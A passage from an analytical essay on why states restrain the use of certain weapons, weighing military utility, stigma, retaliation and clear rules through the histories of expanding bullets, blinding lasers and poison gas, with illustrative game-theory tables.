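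Stigma has also given way under pressure. Iraq justified its use of gas as defence of its homeland, and the American plan of 1953 shows that Eisenhower's government was prepared to override the nuclear taboo to end a stalemate. But the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Neither state was fighting for its survival, so these cases show that stigma can survive defeat abroad, but not whether it would hold in a more desperate war.

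One way to choose between the two explanations is to check the order of events. If stigma lowers a weapon's value, armies should judge the weapon useful at first and neglect it after the stigma takes hold. If uselessness produces stigma, armies should judge the weapon ineffective before the stigma develops.

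## The view that retaliation and clear rules sustain restraint

The utility thesis and the argument from stigma both explain restraint by what a state thinks of the weapon. A third view holds that a government keeps a ban because it expects the enemy to notice a violation and retaliate, and because both sides know what the ban forbids. On this view, restraint can last even if the weapon is useful and carries no stigma, as long as each side prefers a war in which neither uses it to one in which both do.

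Scharre and Lamberth combine this view with their argument about military value. They write that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. One of their examples is the German sawback bayonet of the First World War, which had a serrated edge for cutting wood and reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it without an agreement, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers caught with one.

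### When the threat of retaliation is enough

A simple repeated game shows when the threat of retaliation should work. In each round, two states at war decide whether to use a banned weapon. If both abstain, each gets 0. A state that uses the weapon alone gains *a* for one round. From then on, both sides use it and each loses *h* per round. The number *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is close to 1 if the government expects a long war and close to 0 if it expects the war to end within days.

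Breaking the rule brings *a* now and costs *hd* + *hd*² + *hd*³ and so on, which adds up to *hd*/(1 − *d*). Restraint survives if this cost is at least as large as *a*, which is the same as

*d* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *h*).

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *a* | *h* | Restraint survives if *d* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from using the weapon alone | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
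| Large gain, same harm from mutual use | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Large gain, much greater harm from mutual use | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Victim cannot retaliate | 20 | 0 | 1, so restraint fails |

The weapon in the third row gives a surprise attacker twenty times as much as the weapon in the first, yet it is no harder to restrain, because mutual use is also twenty times as harmful. In the game, restraint depends on the one-sided gain relative to the mutual harm, while under the utility thesis it depends only on the gain. The two explanations therefore differ most on weapons that would help either side a great deal if the other did not have them.

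The enemy must also notice the violation. If that takes two rounds, the violator collects *a* twice before retaliation starts, and the threshold in the first row rises from 0.2 to about 0.45.

The game assumes that both sides lose from mutual use, which is not always true. The political scientist James Morrow describes two other possibilities in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a book draft. If each side would lose more than it gained from a violation, whatever the enemy did, neither needs an agreement. If only one side prefers restraint, the other will probably break any agreement made before the war, because the threat of retaliation in kind does not deter it. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a review of the finished book, Posner adds that a state may also break a rule that disadvantages its enemy, because it cannot expect the enemy to comply.

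Morrow argues that restraint is hardest to sustain when one side is about to win, because a defeated enemy cannot retaliate. This contradicts the common view that desperate losers break the rules first. He expects states that want a military advantage from a violation to seek it early in a war. If the first violation comes late, he expects the winning side to commit it.

If the threat of retaliation sustains restraint, states should use banned weapons mainly against enemies who cannot retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth point out that in the Second World War Germany never used gas against powers that could respond with gas, though it used it extensively against others. The American decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam is harder to explain this way, since North Vietnam had none. One can add the risk of a wider war or of setting a precedent to *h*, but if *h* includes every bad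 consequence of using a weapon, the explanation fits any outcome.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The game has a stable outcome in which both sides use the weapon, as well as one in which both abstain. If each side expects the other to use the weapon, neither gains by holding back alone. Enemies therefore need to arrive at the same expectation, often without being able to negotiate.

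The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opposing sides do so by settling on a focal point, a line so conspicuous that each side expects the other to choose it too. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), two people who must divide $100 without communicating can both settle on an equal split. The same reasoning applies to open bargaining. Someone who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

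Schelling applied this to the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War. Both sides could understand "no gas" without guessing, but "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces, only in shells, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and many might have favoured neither side. But each government could only have guessed which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have prevented any limit.

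Schelling gave the same explanation for why nuclear weapons were not used in the Korean War. The two sides could recognise a line between atomic bombs and everything else, but hardly a limit on the size of atomic bombs or on their targets. The line did not have to be logical. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that a nuclear bomb is different from an equal weight of high explosive dropped in a single attack because everybody knows it is different.

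On this account, a treaty is useful mainly because it makes clear what is prohibited. Schelling thought the Geneva Protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, with retaliation as the only means of enforcing it. He did not think the Protocol explained why nobody used gas.

Schelling wrote that his argument helps in guessing which terms enemies might agree on, but not in judging how likely they are to agree. It is also easy to call a line conspicuous after it has held. A ban on sinking merchant ships without warning failed even though it too was simple to state.

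### What makes a limit workable

The second half of Scharre and Lamberth's framework, which draws on Schelling, concerns whether states can make a limit work. States must agree clearly on what they are giving up, be able to keep the rule in practice, and be able to tell whether others are keeping it. It also helps if success depends on only a few states, as in the Cold War, when most agreements needed only Washington and Moscow to lead. Earlier successes make later ones easier, as the ban on mines probably did for the ban on cluster munitions.

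Governments cannot always keep their own rules, because they do not fully control their forces. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, gives the example of German bombers that hit central London by mistake in August 1940, after which British and German restraint in bombing cities collapsed. States can sometimes tell whether others are complying without inspectors. Neither the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets nor the Geneva Protocol has a formal verification system.

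The clearest pattern Scharre and Lamberth find is that complete bans outlast rules that permit some uses. They count the bans on exploding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions as largely successful. Rules that let aircraft and submarines attack only some targets failed because states at war went on to attack the forbidden ones too. The main exceptions are the American and Soviet missile treaties, which worked for a time despite their complicated rules. Scharre and Lamberth say these treaties worked because they had few parties and limited what each side built in peacetime, when the pressure to cheat is lower.

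This pattern does not show that simplicity alone made the bans last, because states may accept a complete ban when they can spare the weapon and insist on exceptions when they cannot. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint on submarines and aircraft might have succeeded if states had banned them entirely. But governments twice considered this simple rule for submarines and declined to adopt it. Scharre and Lamberth's list of successes also dates from 2022, before five European states left the mine treaty.

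### Compliance in the wars of the twentieth century

The best statistical evidence on reciprocity comes from Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and the longer analysis in his book draft. He covered the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, 48 wars by Lamberth and Scharre's count. Each case covers one state's treatment of one enemy on one issue throughout the fighting. For example, French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and German treatment of French prisoners count as separate cases.

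Morrow and his assistants searched histories and press reports for violations. They scored the severity and frequency of the violations, each on a scale of one to four, and combined the scores into four levels of compliance. They also recorded how clearly each act broke the law and whether the state had ordered it. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent low compliance and 6 percent none.

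Morrow found that enemies usually complied to a similar degree. The two sides' compliance was at the same level in just over half of the cases and differed by more than one level in only 7 percent. Where one side behaved far worse, the other usually had little ability to retaliate. In seven cases a state chose to keep treating enemy wounded humanely despite frequent major violations by the other side, but Morrow concluded that such one-sided restraint is rare.

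Compliance depended as much on the issue as on the enemy's behaviour. Morrow left out declarations of war, which happen only once, and ranked the other eight issues by average compliance.

| Rank | Issue | Who is typically able to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Troops whose commanders have issued the weapons |
| 2 | Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders |
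| 3 | Conduct at sea | Ship captains |
| 4 | Aerial bombing | Pilots |
| 5 | Cultural property | Individual soldiers |
| 6 | Treatment of the wounded | Individual soldiers |
| 7 | Prisoners of war | Individual soldiers |
| 8 | Treatment of civilians | Individual soldiers |

Morrow explains the ranking by how many people can break each rule. Any soldier can shoot a man who is trying to surrender, and the enemy cannot tell whether he was following orders. If the enemy retaliates, the rule may collapse even though neither government wanted it to. A soldier can use gas only if his commanders give it to him, so a gas attack is almost certainly deliberate.

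Chemical and biological weapons rank first for compliance, but this is weaker evidence for the ban than it appears. Morrow counted a state as fully compliant if the specialist histories mention no use, and he assumed that every state could have made such weapons. Some of these states may have had no realistic way to make them, in which case their compliance says little about the ban's strength. Aerial bombing ranks fourth even though the great powers destroyed whole cities, perhaps because the ranking counts each pair of enemies once, regardless of the size of their air forces.

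In the raw figures, states that had ratified a treaty behaved much like states that had not. After adjusting for other factors, however, Morrow found that reciprocal responses were between 28 and 162 percent stronger when both sides had ratified. Full compliance was also somewhat more common. Ratification led democracies to show more unilateral restraint, but it had no such effect on other states.

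On the four issues at the top of the ranking, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of the cases where both had ratified the relevant treaty, and in 37 percent of those where neither had. Part of this gap may come from aerial bombing, because Morrow found no ratified treaty on it, so every bombing case is in the group where neither side had ratified.

These results partly conflict with Scharre and Lamberth's judgement that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. They cite binding treaties that states broke and tacit restraint that lasted, such as the Soviet and American decisions not to pursue neutron bombs. Morrow's findings suggest that law can matter even when it does not ensure compliance, because when both sides have accepted a treaty, each knows what the other will treat as a violation.

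His evidence for the importance of clear rules is weaker. When both sides had ratified the treaty, states retaliated about as strongly against legally doubtful acts as against clear violations, though he had only ten such doubtful cases. They retaliated more strongly against clear violations only when at least one side had not ratified.

Morrow also found little evidence that states regularly respond to a violation on one issue with a violation on another. If states normally retaliate on the same issue, a state without gas weapons may find it hard to deter a gas attack.

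The data are a poor test of whether compliance comes from fear of retaliation or from a weapon's lack of usefulness. When both sides comply, nobody can tell from the scores whether they feared each other or had no wish to break the rule. Morrow also compared the effects of ratification, type of government, relative power and the intensity of the war, but not of the military advantage each violation offered. Gas could rank first because retaliation deterred its use, or because armies did not much want it.

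### When monitoring is itself a danger

Retaliation requires each side to know what the other is doing, but this monitoring can endanger the state being watched. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main obstacle to agreements that limit what states build. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn where the permitted ones are, how well the base is guarded and how weak the army is.

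In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to check that it does not. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of detection reaches 80 percent, but that inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of detecting it would expose the inspected state to attack. No level of inspection then satisfies both states, although both would be better off with a deal.

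Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating. The other state would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Until a violation occurred, both would save the cost of an arms race. This result contradicts the idea that states can never agree to limit a highly useful weapon, but it depends on a kind of monitoring that rarely exists.

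Their main example is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

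Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Recorded meetings in which Saddam and his officials discussed the risk are strong evidence that he feared inspections. It is less certain that inspections would have satisfied an American government that was also trying to remove him.

Britain also worried between the world wars that inspections would expose its weakness. Governments could count one another's battleships without inspectors, but not their reserves of aircraft and soldiers. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The cabinet also feared that inspections would show France how little a British promise of protection against Germany was worth. Britain resisted inspections,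 and the talks on general disarmament failed.

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections also gave opportunities for spying. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

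This problem is much smaller for a ban on use alone. Soldiers usually know when they are under gas attack, so their government can learn of a violation without access to enemy factories. Such a ban also lets both sides keep the stocks they need to retaliate. A ban on possession takes away those stocks, so its members depend more on detecting a secret programme before it produces weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore provides for inspections.

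## Expanding bullets and blinding lasers: what armies gave up

The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers are among the most durable weapons prohibitions. Supporters of the utility thesis say both bans lasted because substitutes remained legal. If they are right, armed forces should have considered the weapons dispensable before each ban took effect. Most armed forces did, but Britain strongly resisted giving up its expanding bullets, and the US Army was close to producing a blinding laser.

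### From exploding to expanding bullets

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, was the forerunner of both bans. According to *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*, the Russian army developed a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hitting something hard, for use against enemy ammunition. A later version also exploded in soft material, including the human body, and there was concern that soldiers were firing it at people. The declaration covered both versions, so the states that signed it gave up even the original bullet, which had a clear military purpose. They could still use either version against anyone who had not signed, including the peoples they fought in their colonies.

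Expanding bullets came from a different technical change. Armies had long fired bullets of bare lead, which deform easily. In the 1880s France introduced a smaller, faster cartridge with smokeless powder, which had greater range and accuracy, as 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015) explains. Lead clogged the grooves of the new rifles, so armies enclosed the bullet in a hard metal jacket. A full-metal-jacket bullet tends to keep its shape and may pass straight through a person, leaving a narrow wound. An expanding bullet has some exposed lead or a hollow at its tip, which makes the front flatten on impact. The bullet then cuts a wider path, releases more energy inside the body and is less likely to pass through.

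### Britain's defence of the Dum Dum

British officers complained that the new jacketed bullet did not stop a charging enemy. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate at The Hague in 1899, said the bullet of the army's Lee-Metford rifle was 8 millimetres across, compared with 12 for the earlier Martini rifle and 20 for the musket ball. Because striking area grows with the square of the diameter, the new bullet had less than half the striking area of the Martini's (8²/12² ≈ 0.44) and about a sixth of the musket ball's (8²/20² = 0.16).

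*The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an early history that takes the British and American side, reprints the British government's account of the Chitral campaign of 1895. The jacketed bullet had drilled through bones without breaking them, and some of the men it hit kept fighting. The Indian army responded in 1896 with a partly uncovered bullet from its arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. In Britain, a committee recommended two new designs. The government chose the hollow-nosed Mark IV, which caused less severe wounds than the other, and called its stopping effect the minimum necessary.

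These judgements predate the ban and draw on recent fighting, so they are good evidence that Britain valued the bullets, but weaker evidence of how much better the bullets were. Ardagh described one man who walked to a British hospital after being hit five times, and said that most of the wounded men who escaped after the battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, had wounds from small British bullets. He did not say how many shots each type of rifle had fired, so the numbers cannot show which bullet worked better. He also did not say whether the small British bullets were fully jacketed, although the historian Maartje Abbenhuis reports in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* (2026) that Britain also used expanding bullets in Sudan.

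Other armies saw no need for expanding bullets. The American and German delegates said their forces were satisfied with the bullets they had. The Dutch delegate, Jonkheer van Karnebeek, told the British that Dutch troops, who also fought colonial wars, liked jacketed bullets because they could reach enemies behind jungle cover and stockades. His experts believed that a bullet with more stopping power had less penetrating power. Even in colonial warfare, the better bullet therefore depended on whether the enemy was charging or behind cover.

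A committee of the conference adopted the ban by 20 votes to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. Few armies except Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so most of the states in favour gave up little. Van Karnebeek argued that Britain would not lose much either, because the ban would apply only in wars between states that had accepted it. Britain could go on using the bullets in its colonial wars. The British delegates still refused, saying the text condemned a bullet their experts did not consider needlessly cruel. They also wanted to be free to improve the design.

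Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, objected to defining the ban by details of the bullet's construction. He proposed forbidding any bullet that did more than necessary to put a man out of action. He warned that the committee's wording would let designers legally produce a bullet that turned end over end inside the body, which might be crueller than the Dum Dum. The conference never voted on his proposal. Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013) reprints an editorial in which the American editor William Conant Church accused the delegates of hypocrisy, citing a claim that Russia's latest rifle bullet made worse wounds than the Dum Dum.

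### Why Britain gave way

Britain changed its public position on using the bullets before it accepted the ban. In October 1899, at the start of the South African War, a minister told Parliament that British troops there were not using hollow-pointed bullets. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the member who had asked replied that the minister had earlier shown him a hollow-pointed sample. The minister insisted that the bullet was completely covered. If he was right, Britain was avoiding hollow-pointed bullets without any legal obligation. Either public disapproval or fear of retaliation could explain this, because the Boers were of European descent and had modern rifles.

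Britain joined the declaration in 1907. Its military delegates had recommended doing so only if every state accepted the ban, because they did not want British troops to face expanding bullets without having any themselves. Their advice fits reciprocity better than the idea that Britain thought the bullets useless. Andrew's *Over a century of service* traces how British rifle bullets went from full jackets to exposed and hollow tips, then back to a full jacket with the Mark VI.

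Meanwhile, new bullets began to behave as Crozier had predicted. France, Germany and Russia adopted pointed bullets, which fly better than round-nosed ones, and Britain followed in 1911. A pointed bullet has its centre of gravity near the back, so it would fly tail first if the rifle did not spin it. Inside the body, the spin no longer keeps it stable, and it often tumbles. 1914-1918-online describes the damage as arguably worse than a Dum Dum's. The armies now had a legal bullet that could do much of what Britain had wanted, though they had not chosen it for this reason.

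As a substitute, the pointed bullet may help explain why armies later had little reason to go back to expanding rifle bullets. It cannot explain why Britain joined the declaration, because Britain did so four years before it adopted the pointed bullet. Even in 1914, few people knew how badly pointed bullets could wound.

During the First World War, each side accused the other of using Dum Dums, often because pointed bullets had tumbled and caused similar wounds. Germany had a better case against a flat-nosed British revolver bullet. Britain hastily withdrew it from the front but kept other unjacketed revolver bullets that were also likely to expand. Several armies short of weapons issued old rifles that fired bare lead bullets, which people at the time did not consider illegal. Soldiers sometimes filed down the tips of their bullets, but this made the bullets inaccurate and could damage the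 rifle.

Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation of the declaration up to 2003. Judging by the British revolver bullets, that finding seems to depend partly on how strictly one reads the text. Still, none of the main armies returned to expanding bullets as standard rifle ammunition, even in a war in which several of them used gas.

### American practice and the police

Abbenhuis notes that expanding bullets became common among hunters and police soon after the 1899 conference. Police officers often fire at close range with bystanders nearby, so they have good reason to want a bullet that stays in its target. Their choice shows that expanding bullets are useful for some purposes, but not that an army needs them in battle.

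The United States never joined the declaration, but the rule still influenced what ammunition its forces used. In *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition*, the former Pentagon lawyer W. Hays Parks (2012) describes a target-shooting bullet with a small opening at its tip. The manufacturing process leaves this opening, and the bullet does not expand easily. In Army tests, the bullet was 36 percent more accurate at 300 metres than the existing competition ammunition.

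Army lawyers approved the bullet for competitions in 1980, in boxes marked "Not for Combat Use", and for combat in 1985. Three years later the Navy, apparently unaware of the second approval, bought 280,000 similar bullets with closed tips, hoping that these would be legal. The armed forces were also slow to ask for permission before the Gulf War of 1991, so snipers did not officially use the bullet there. Parks blames three decades of hesitation on confusion between this bullet and those the declaration bans. The armed forces knew that the bullet was more accurate and avoided it only because it looked like an illegal one, so low utility cannot explain the hesitation.

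Army lawyers also enforced the rule when a bullet did seem to break it. In 2003 they approved a new 6.8-millimetre cartridge for special forces. They then asked for the production bullets to be cut open. These had a deep cavity that the test ammunition lacked, so the lawyers withdrew their approval.

American policy has since become more permissive. A Pentagon review concluded in 2013 that the declaration was not customary law, and the Defense Department's 2015 law-of-war manual allows expanding bullets unless they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury". Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets* makes the strongest military case for them. American soldiers had complained that jacketed rifle bullets passed through enemies without disabling them, particularly in cities. The soldiers had to fire more shots, and bullets that went through their targets or ricocheted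 endangered civilians. In cities, an expanding bullet could be more effective and safer for bystanders.

The Army has applied this argument mainly to pistols. When it said in 2015 that it would consider expanding ammunition, the officer in charge of buying its small arms called the standard rifle round very good and doubted that the Army needed another, according to Army Times' *Army to consider hollow point bullets for new pistol* (2015). The Army required its new pistol to fire both jacketed and hollow-point rounds, according to *XM17/XM18 Modular Handgun System (MHS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. American Rifleman's *The Keefe Report* says that the jacketed round was for use against enemy personnel and the hollow-point for situations where a bullet might go through its target and cause other damage.

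The Army therefore planned to use jacketed bullets against enemy soldiers even after its lawyers had concluded that it could use expanding ones. This is good evidence that jacketed bullets are an adequate substitute in ordinary combat. It is not conclusive, because the Army may also have wanted to avoid criticism or keep using the same ammunition as its allies.

### Laser weapons before the ban

A laser that can damage a gunsight can also injure the eye of the person looking through it, so it was difficult to tell whether the laser weapons of the 1980s and 1990s were meant for equipment or people. The US Army had already cancelled one such weapon by 1984, more than a decade before the ban. It was meant to blind optical sensors such as tank periscopes at a range of 1.6 kilometres, but could also blind soldiers. The news agency report *Blinding-ray cancelled* (NZPA-AP) quotes a defence spokesman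 as saying that the Army had apparently dropped the project when it ranked its research priorities. Since no treaty yet forbade the weapon, this is good evidence that the Army thought other projects more useful.

But American interest in laser weapons continued. In May 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes. The military described them all as ways to disrupt sights and sensors, but most or all could apparently also blind people. In a later report, Human Rights Watch cited some estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding any system. The military sent two of the weapons to the Gulf War but did not use them.

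Other countries were working on similar weapons. The Chinese company Norinco had developed the ZM-87, a "portable laser disturber" that could blind soldiers. Inter Press Service reported in September 1995 that Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Ukraine were also said to be researching blinding lasers. The Soviet Union may already have used some. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a declassified 1987 CIA report alleging deliberate blinding on at least two occasions. Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reprints a statement in which the International Committee of the Red Cross said that states had banned the weapon before anyone used it in battle. That claim was mistaken if the CIA report was right.

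The American system closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers could attach to an M-16 rifle. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that, according to Human Rights Watch, a 1994 Army legal review revealed that it could burn out a person's retinas from up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The Army was about to decide whether to produce it, but in September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the development of lasers designed to blind permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the system the following month.

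Officials disagreed about the reason for the cancellation. The Pentagon's spokesman said its civilian leaders had found the weapon to be of little real value. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that the Army had already spent $23 million on it, and that it needed such a heavy backpack that the soldier could carry nothing else. An Army manager blamed the public stigma of laser weapons and said the system was never meant for use against people, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*. The spokesman had an obvious reason to belittle a weapon his department had just given up, and the manager had an interest in defending one his service had wanted. The cancellation is therefore much weaker evidence of low utility than the Army's decision in the 1980s.

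### What Protocol IV allows

Delegates in Vienna adopted the laser ban on 13 October 1995 as Protocol IV to the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. It covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if they also have other combat functions. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes.

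| Laser system | Status under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Use and transfer forbidden |
| Dazzler, designed to blind temporarily | Allowed |
| Weapon designed to damage sights or sensors | Allowed, even if it incidentally blinds the person using them |
| Rangefinder or target marker | Allowed, even if it incidentally blinds someone |
| Laser designed to kill | Not covered |

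When armed forces use lasers that are still permitted, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people permanently. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" that an army may use a laser to kill a soldier but not to blind him. The distinction makes more sense as a judgement of military need. Armies kept the lasers that find targets, damage equipment or temporarily stop a person from seeing, and American forces later used the last kind, called dazzlers, in Iraq.

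The protocol does not ban developing or storing blinding lasers, and it has no inspection system. Human Rights Watch reported in *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes and that President Clinton had promised to follow the protocol before the Senate ratified it. The group also suspected the Pentagon of turning some of the old weapons into dazzlers with "a less apparent blinding attribute". A laser that dazzles at long range may injure the eye at short range, so outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds apart.

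Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The second claim conflicts with the CIA's allegation against the Soviet Union, but the allegation concerns the years before the ban.

The best argument for the military value of blinding lasers is that they would have frightened soldiers and permanently removed them from the war. A military psychologist's report for the Red Cross, cited by Inter Press Service, found that soldiers especially fear blindness. A permanently blinded soldier, unlike a dazzled one, cannot fight again the next day, and his army must also care for him. According to its statement in an Acronym Institute release, the Red Cross believed that rifle-sized blinding lasers had been close to large-scale production, which suggests that some buyers expected them to be useful. But rifles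 and artillery also remove soldiers permanently, and dazzlers can stop a gunner from aiming, so blinding lasers mainly added fear of the injury itself.

### The price of giving them up

Expanding bullets and blinding lasers both had some military use, but they added little to what most armies could already do. Armies that gave up expanding rifle bullets lost some stopping power at close range but gained penetration, and pointed bullets later restored much of the stopping power. Armies that gave up blinding lasers lost one way of causing permanent injury.

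The governments that accepted these bans were less willing to limit weapons they valued more. At The Hague in 1899, delegates also discussed a promise not to adopt automatic rifles, which no army yet had. Russia was the only great power in favour, and the proposal failed. The 1995 review conference that adopted the laser protocol was also supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, which many armies already used. It did not finish that task in that session, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

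Britain's decision to give up expanding bullets is harder to explain with the utility thesis. The army had said its soldiers needed these bullets, and it gave them up before it had the pointed bullet. The declaration would also have let Britain keep them for colonial wars, where it thought they were most useful, but Britain withdrew them from general service after 1907 anyway.

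## Chemical weapons: useless, or useful and still renounced

The military usefulness of poison gas is harder to judge than that of expanding bullets or blinding lasers, because armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War but left it in storage through most of the Second. Scharre and Lamberth consider it useful and Watts does not, and the history partly supports both views.

### From the Hague declaration to the Geneva Protocol

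The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany maintained that this was legal because a cylinder is not a projectile. Within about a year, however, both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. The declaration also provided that it would lapse if a non-party joined the war, as the United States did in 1917.

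The gas at Ypres opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Allied soldiers soon had masks, though the first were crude. Britain replied with gas at Loos that September, and in places the wind blew it back over British troops. Armies later fired more of their gas in artillery shells, which made them less dependent on the wind. In 1918 German gunners fired gas at enemy batteries so that the crews had to work in masks or leave their guns.

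Gas killed or injured about 1.3 million soldiers in the war. About 90,000 of them died, or roughly 7 percent of gas casualties and 1 percent of all military deaths. These are rough estimates, particularly for Russia, which probably suffered more than half of the gas deaths. Gas accounted for a larger share of injuries than of deaths. It caused more than a quarter of American battle casualties, but only about one in fifty of the Americans it injured or killed died. Gas was a minor weapon if measured by deaths, but an army trying to put enemy soldiers out of action has reason to count injuries too.

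The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of gas in war, however it was delivered. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that many states signed with "hefty reservations". Those reservations turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so it did not formally bind either country in the Second World War.

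### The case that gas is a poor weapon

The military historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, argues that strong armies gave up gas because it does not work well for them. His first reason is that an enemy can cheaply defeat an expensive chemical arsenal. A modern gas mask cost about $270 when he wrote and a protective suit about $200, together less than the soldier's rifle, while nothing a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton high-explosive bomb.

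Gas also kills fewer people than its reputation suggests. Devereaux cites the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which cult members released nerve gas among crowds in an enclosed space. By his count, they killed 12 people and injured about a thousand. Armies cannot expect such vulnerable targets, so they would need very large amounts of gas to cause mass casualties in the open. Devereaux concludes from First World War casualty figures that the same weight of high explosive is more effective.

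His other argument is that gas is of little use to armies that rely on movement. Since 1918 the strongest armies have fought by what the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the modern system, in which troops use cover and concealment to survive enemy fire and attack by moving faster than the defenders can respond. Gas that lingers obstructs the army that fired it, while gas that disperses quickly does little against well-protected troops. Armies without the equipment or training for this system, or whose rulers do not trust junior officers to act on their own, tend to dig in. Devereaux thinks gas can still be useful when two such armies fight each other.

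This is an argument about marginal utility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one load of gas disables 60 soldiers without masks but only 5 with them. For the same effort, modern permitted weapons disable 70 soldiers and crude ones disable 20, whether or not the soldiers have masks.

| Attacker's permitted weapons | Marginal utility of gas against unprotected troops | Marginal utility of gas against protected troops |
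|---|---|---|
| Modern | −10 | −65 |
| Crude | +40 | −15 |

Gas is worth having only when a poorly armed attacker faces an unprotected enemy. This calculation leaves out how gas affects troops who put their masks on in time, which is the main argument on the other side.

### Unused stocks in the Second World War

Nearly every major power stockpiled gas for the Second World War, and Britain issued masks to its civilians. Devereaux thinks none of them found a situation where using gas was worthwhile. The war was a struggle for survival in which governments had already bombed cities and murdered civilians. He doubts that Stalin, with the German army close to Moscow in 1941, would have held back a war-winning weapon out of conscience or fear of escalation.

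This reasoning relies on the fact that nobody used the weapon to judge its value. It also sets a high standard, since a weapon can be useful without winning a war. Documents from the time show that commanders saw uses for gas. In the summer of 1940, British generals planned to use it against German troops landing on the coast, even if Germany had not used it first, and Churchill supported the preparations. Men crowded onto a beach could not spread out or move on quickly, so most of the usual objections to gas did not apply. The Germans never landed, so the plan was never tested.

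By 1944 the positions were reversed, and Germany was defending against a landing. The American general Omar Bradley wrote after the war that even a small amount of gas on Omaha Beach in Normandy might have made his troops lose their foothold. Germany had gas but did not use it, at a time when Allied bombers could have retaliated against its cities. That summer Churchill asked his military advisers to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because they did not expect gas to be decisive and partly because they feared retaliation. It is difficult to say which reason mattered more.

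The Allies took care to keep their threat of retaliation credible. In 1942 President Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would answer gas attacks on China in kind. The United States also secretly shipped gas bombs to Italy to have them at hand if Germany used gas first. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship carrying these bombs, and the leaking gas injured hundreds of people.

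### The case that gas is useful

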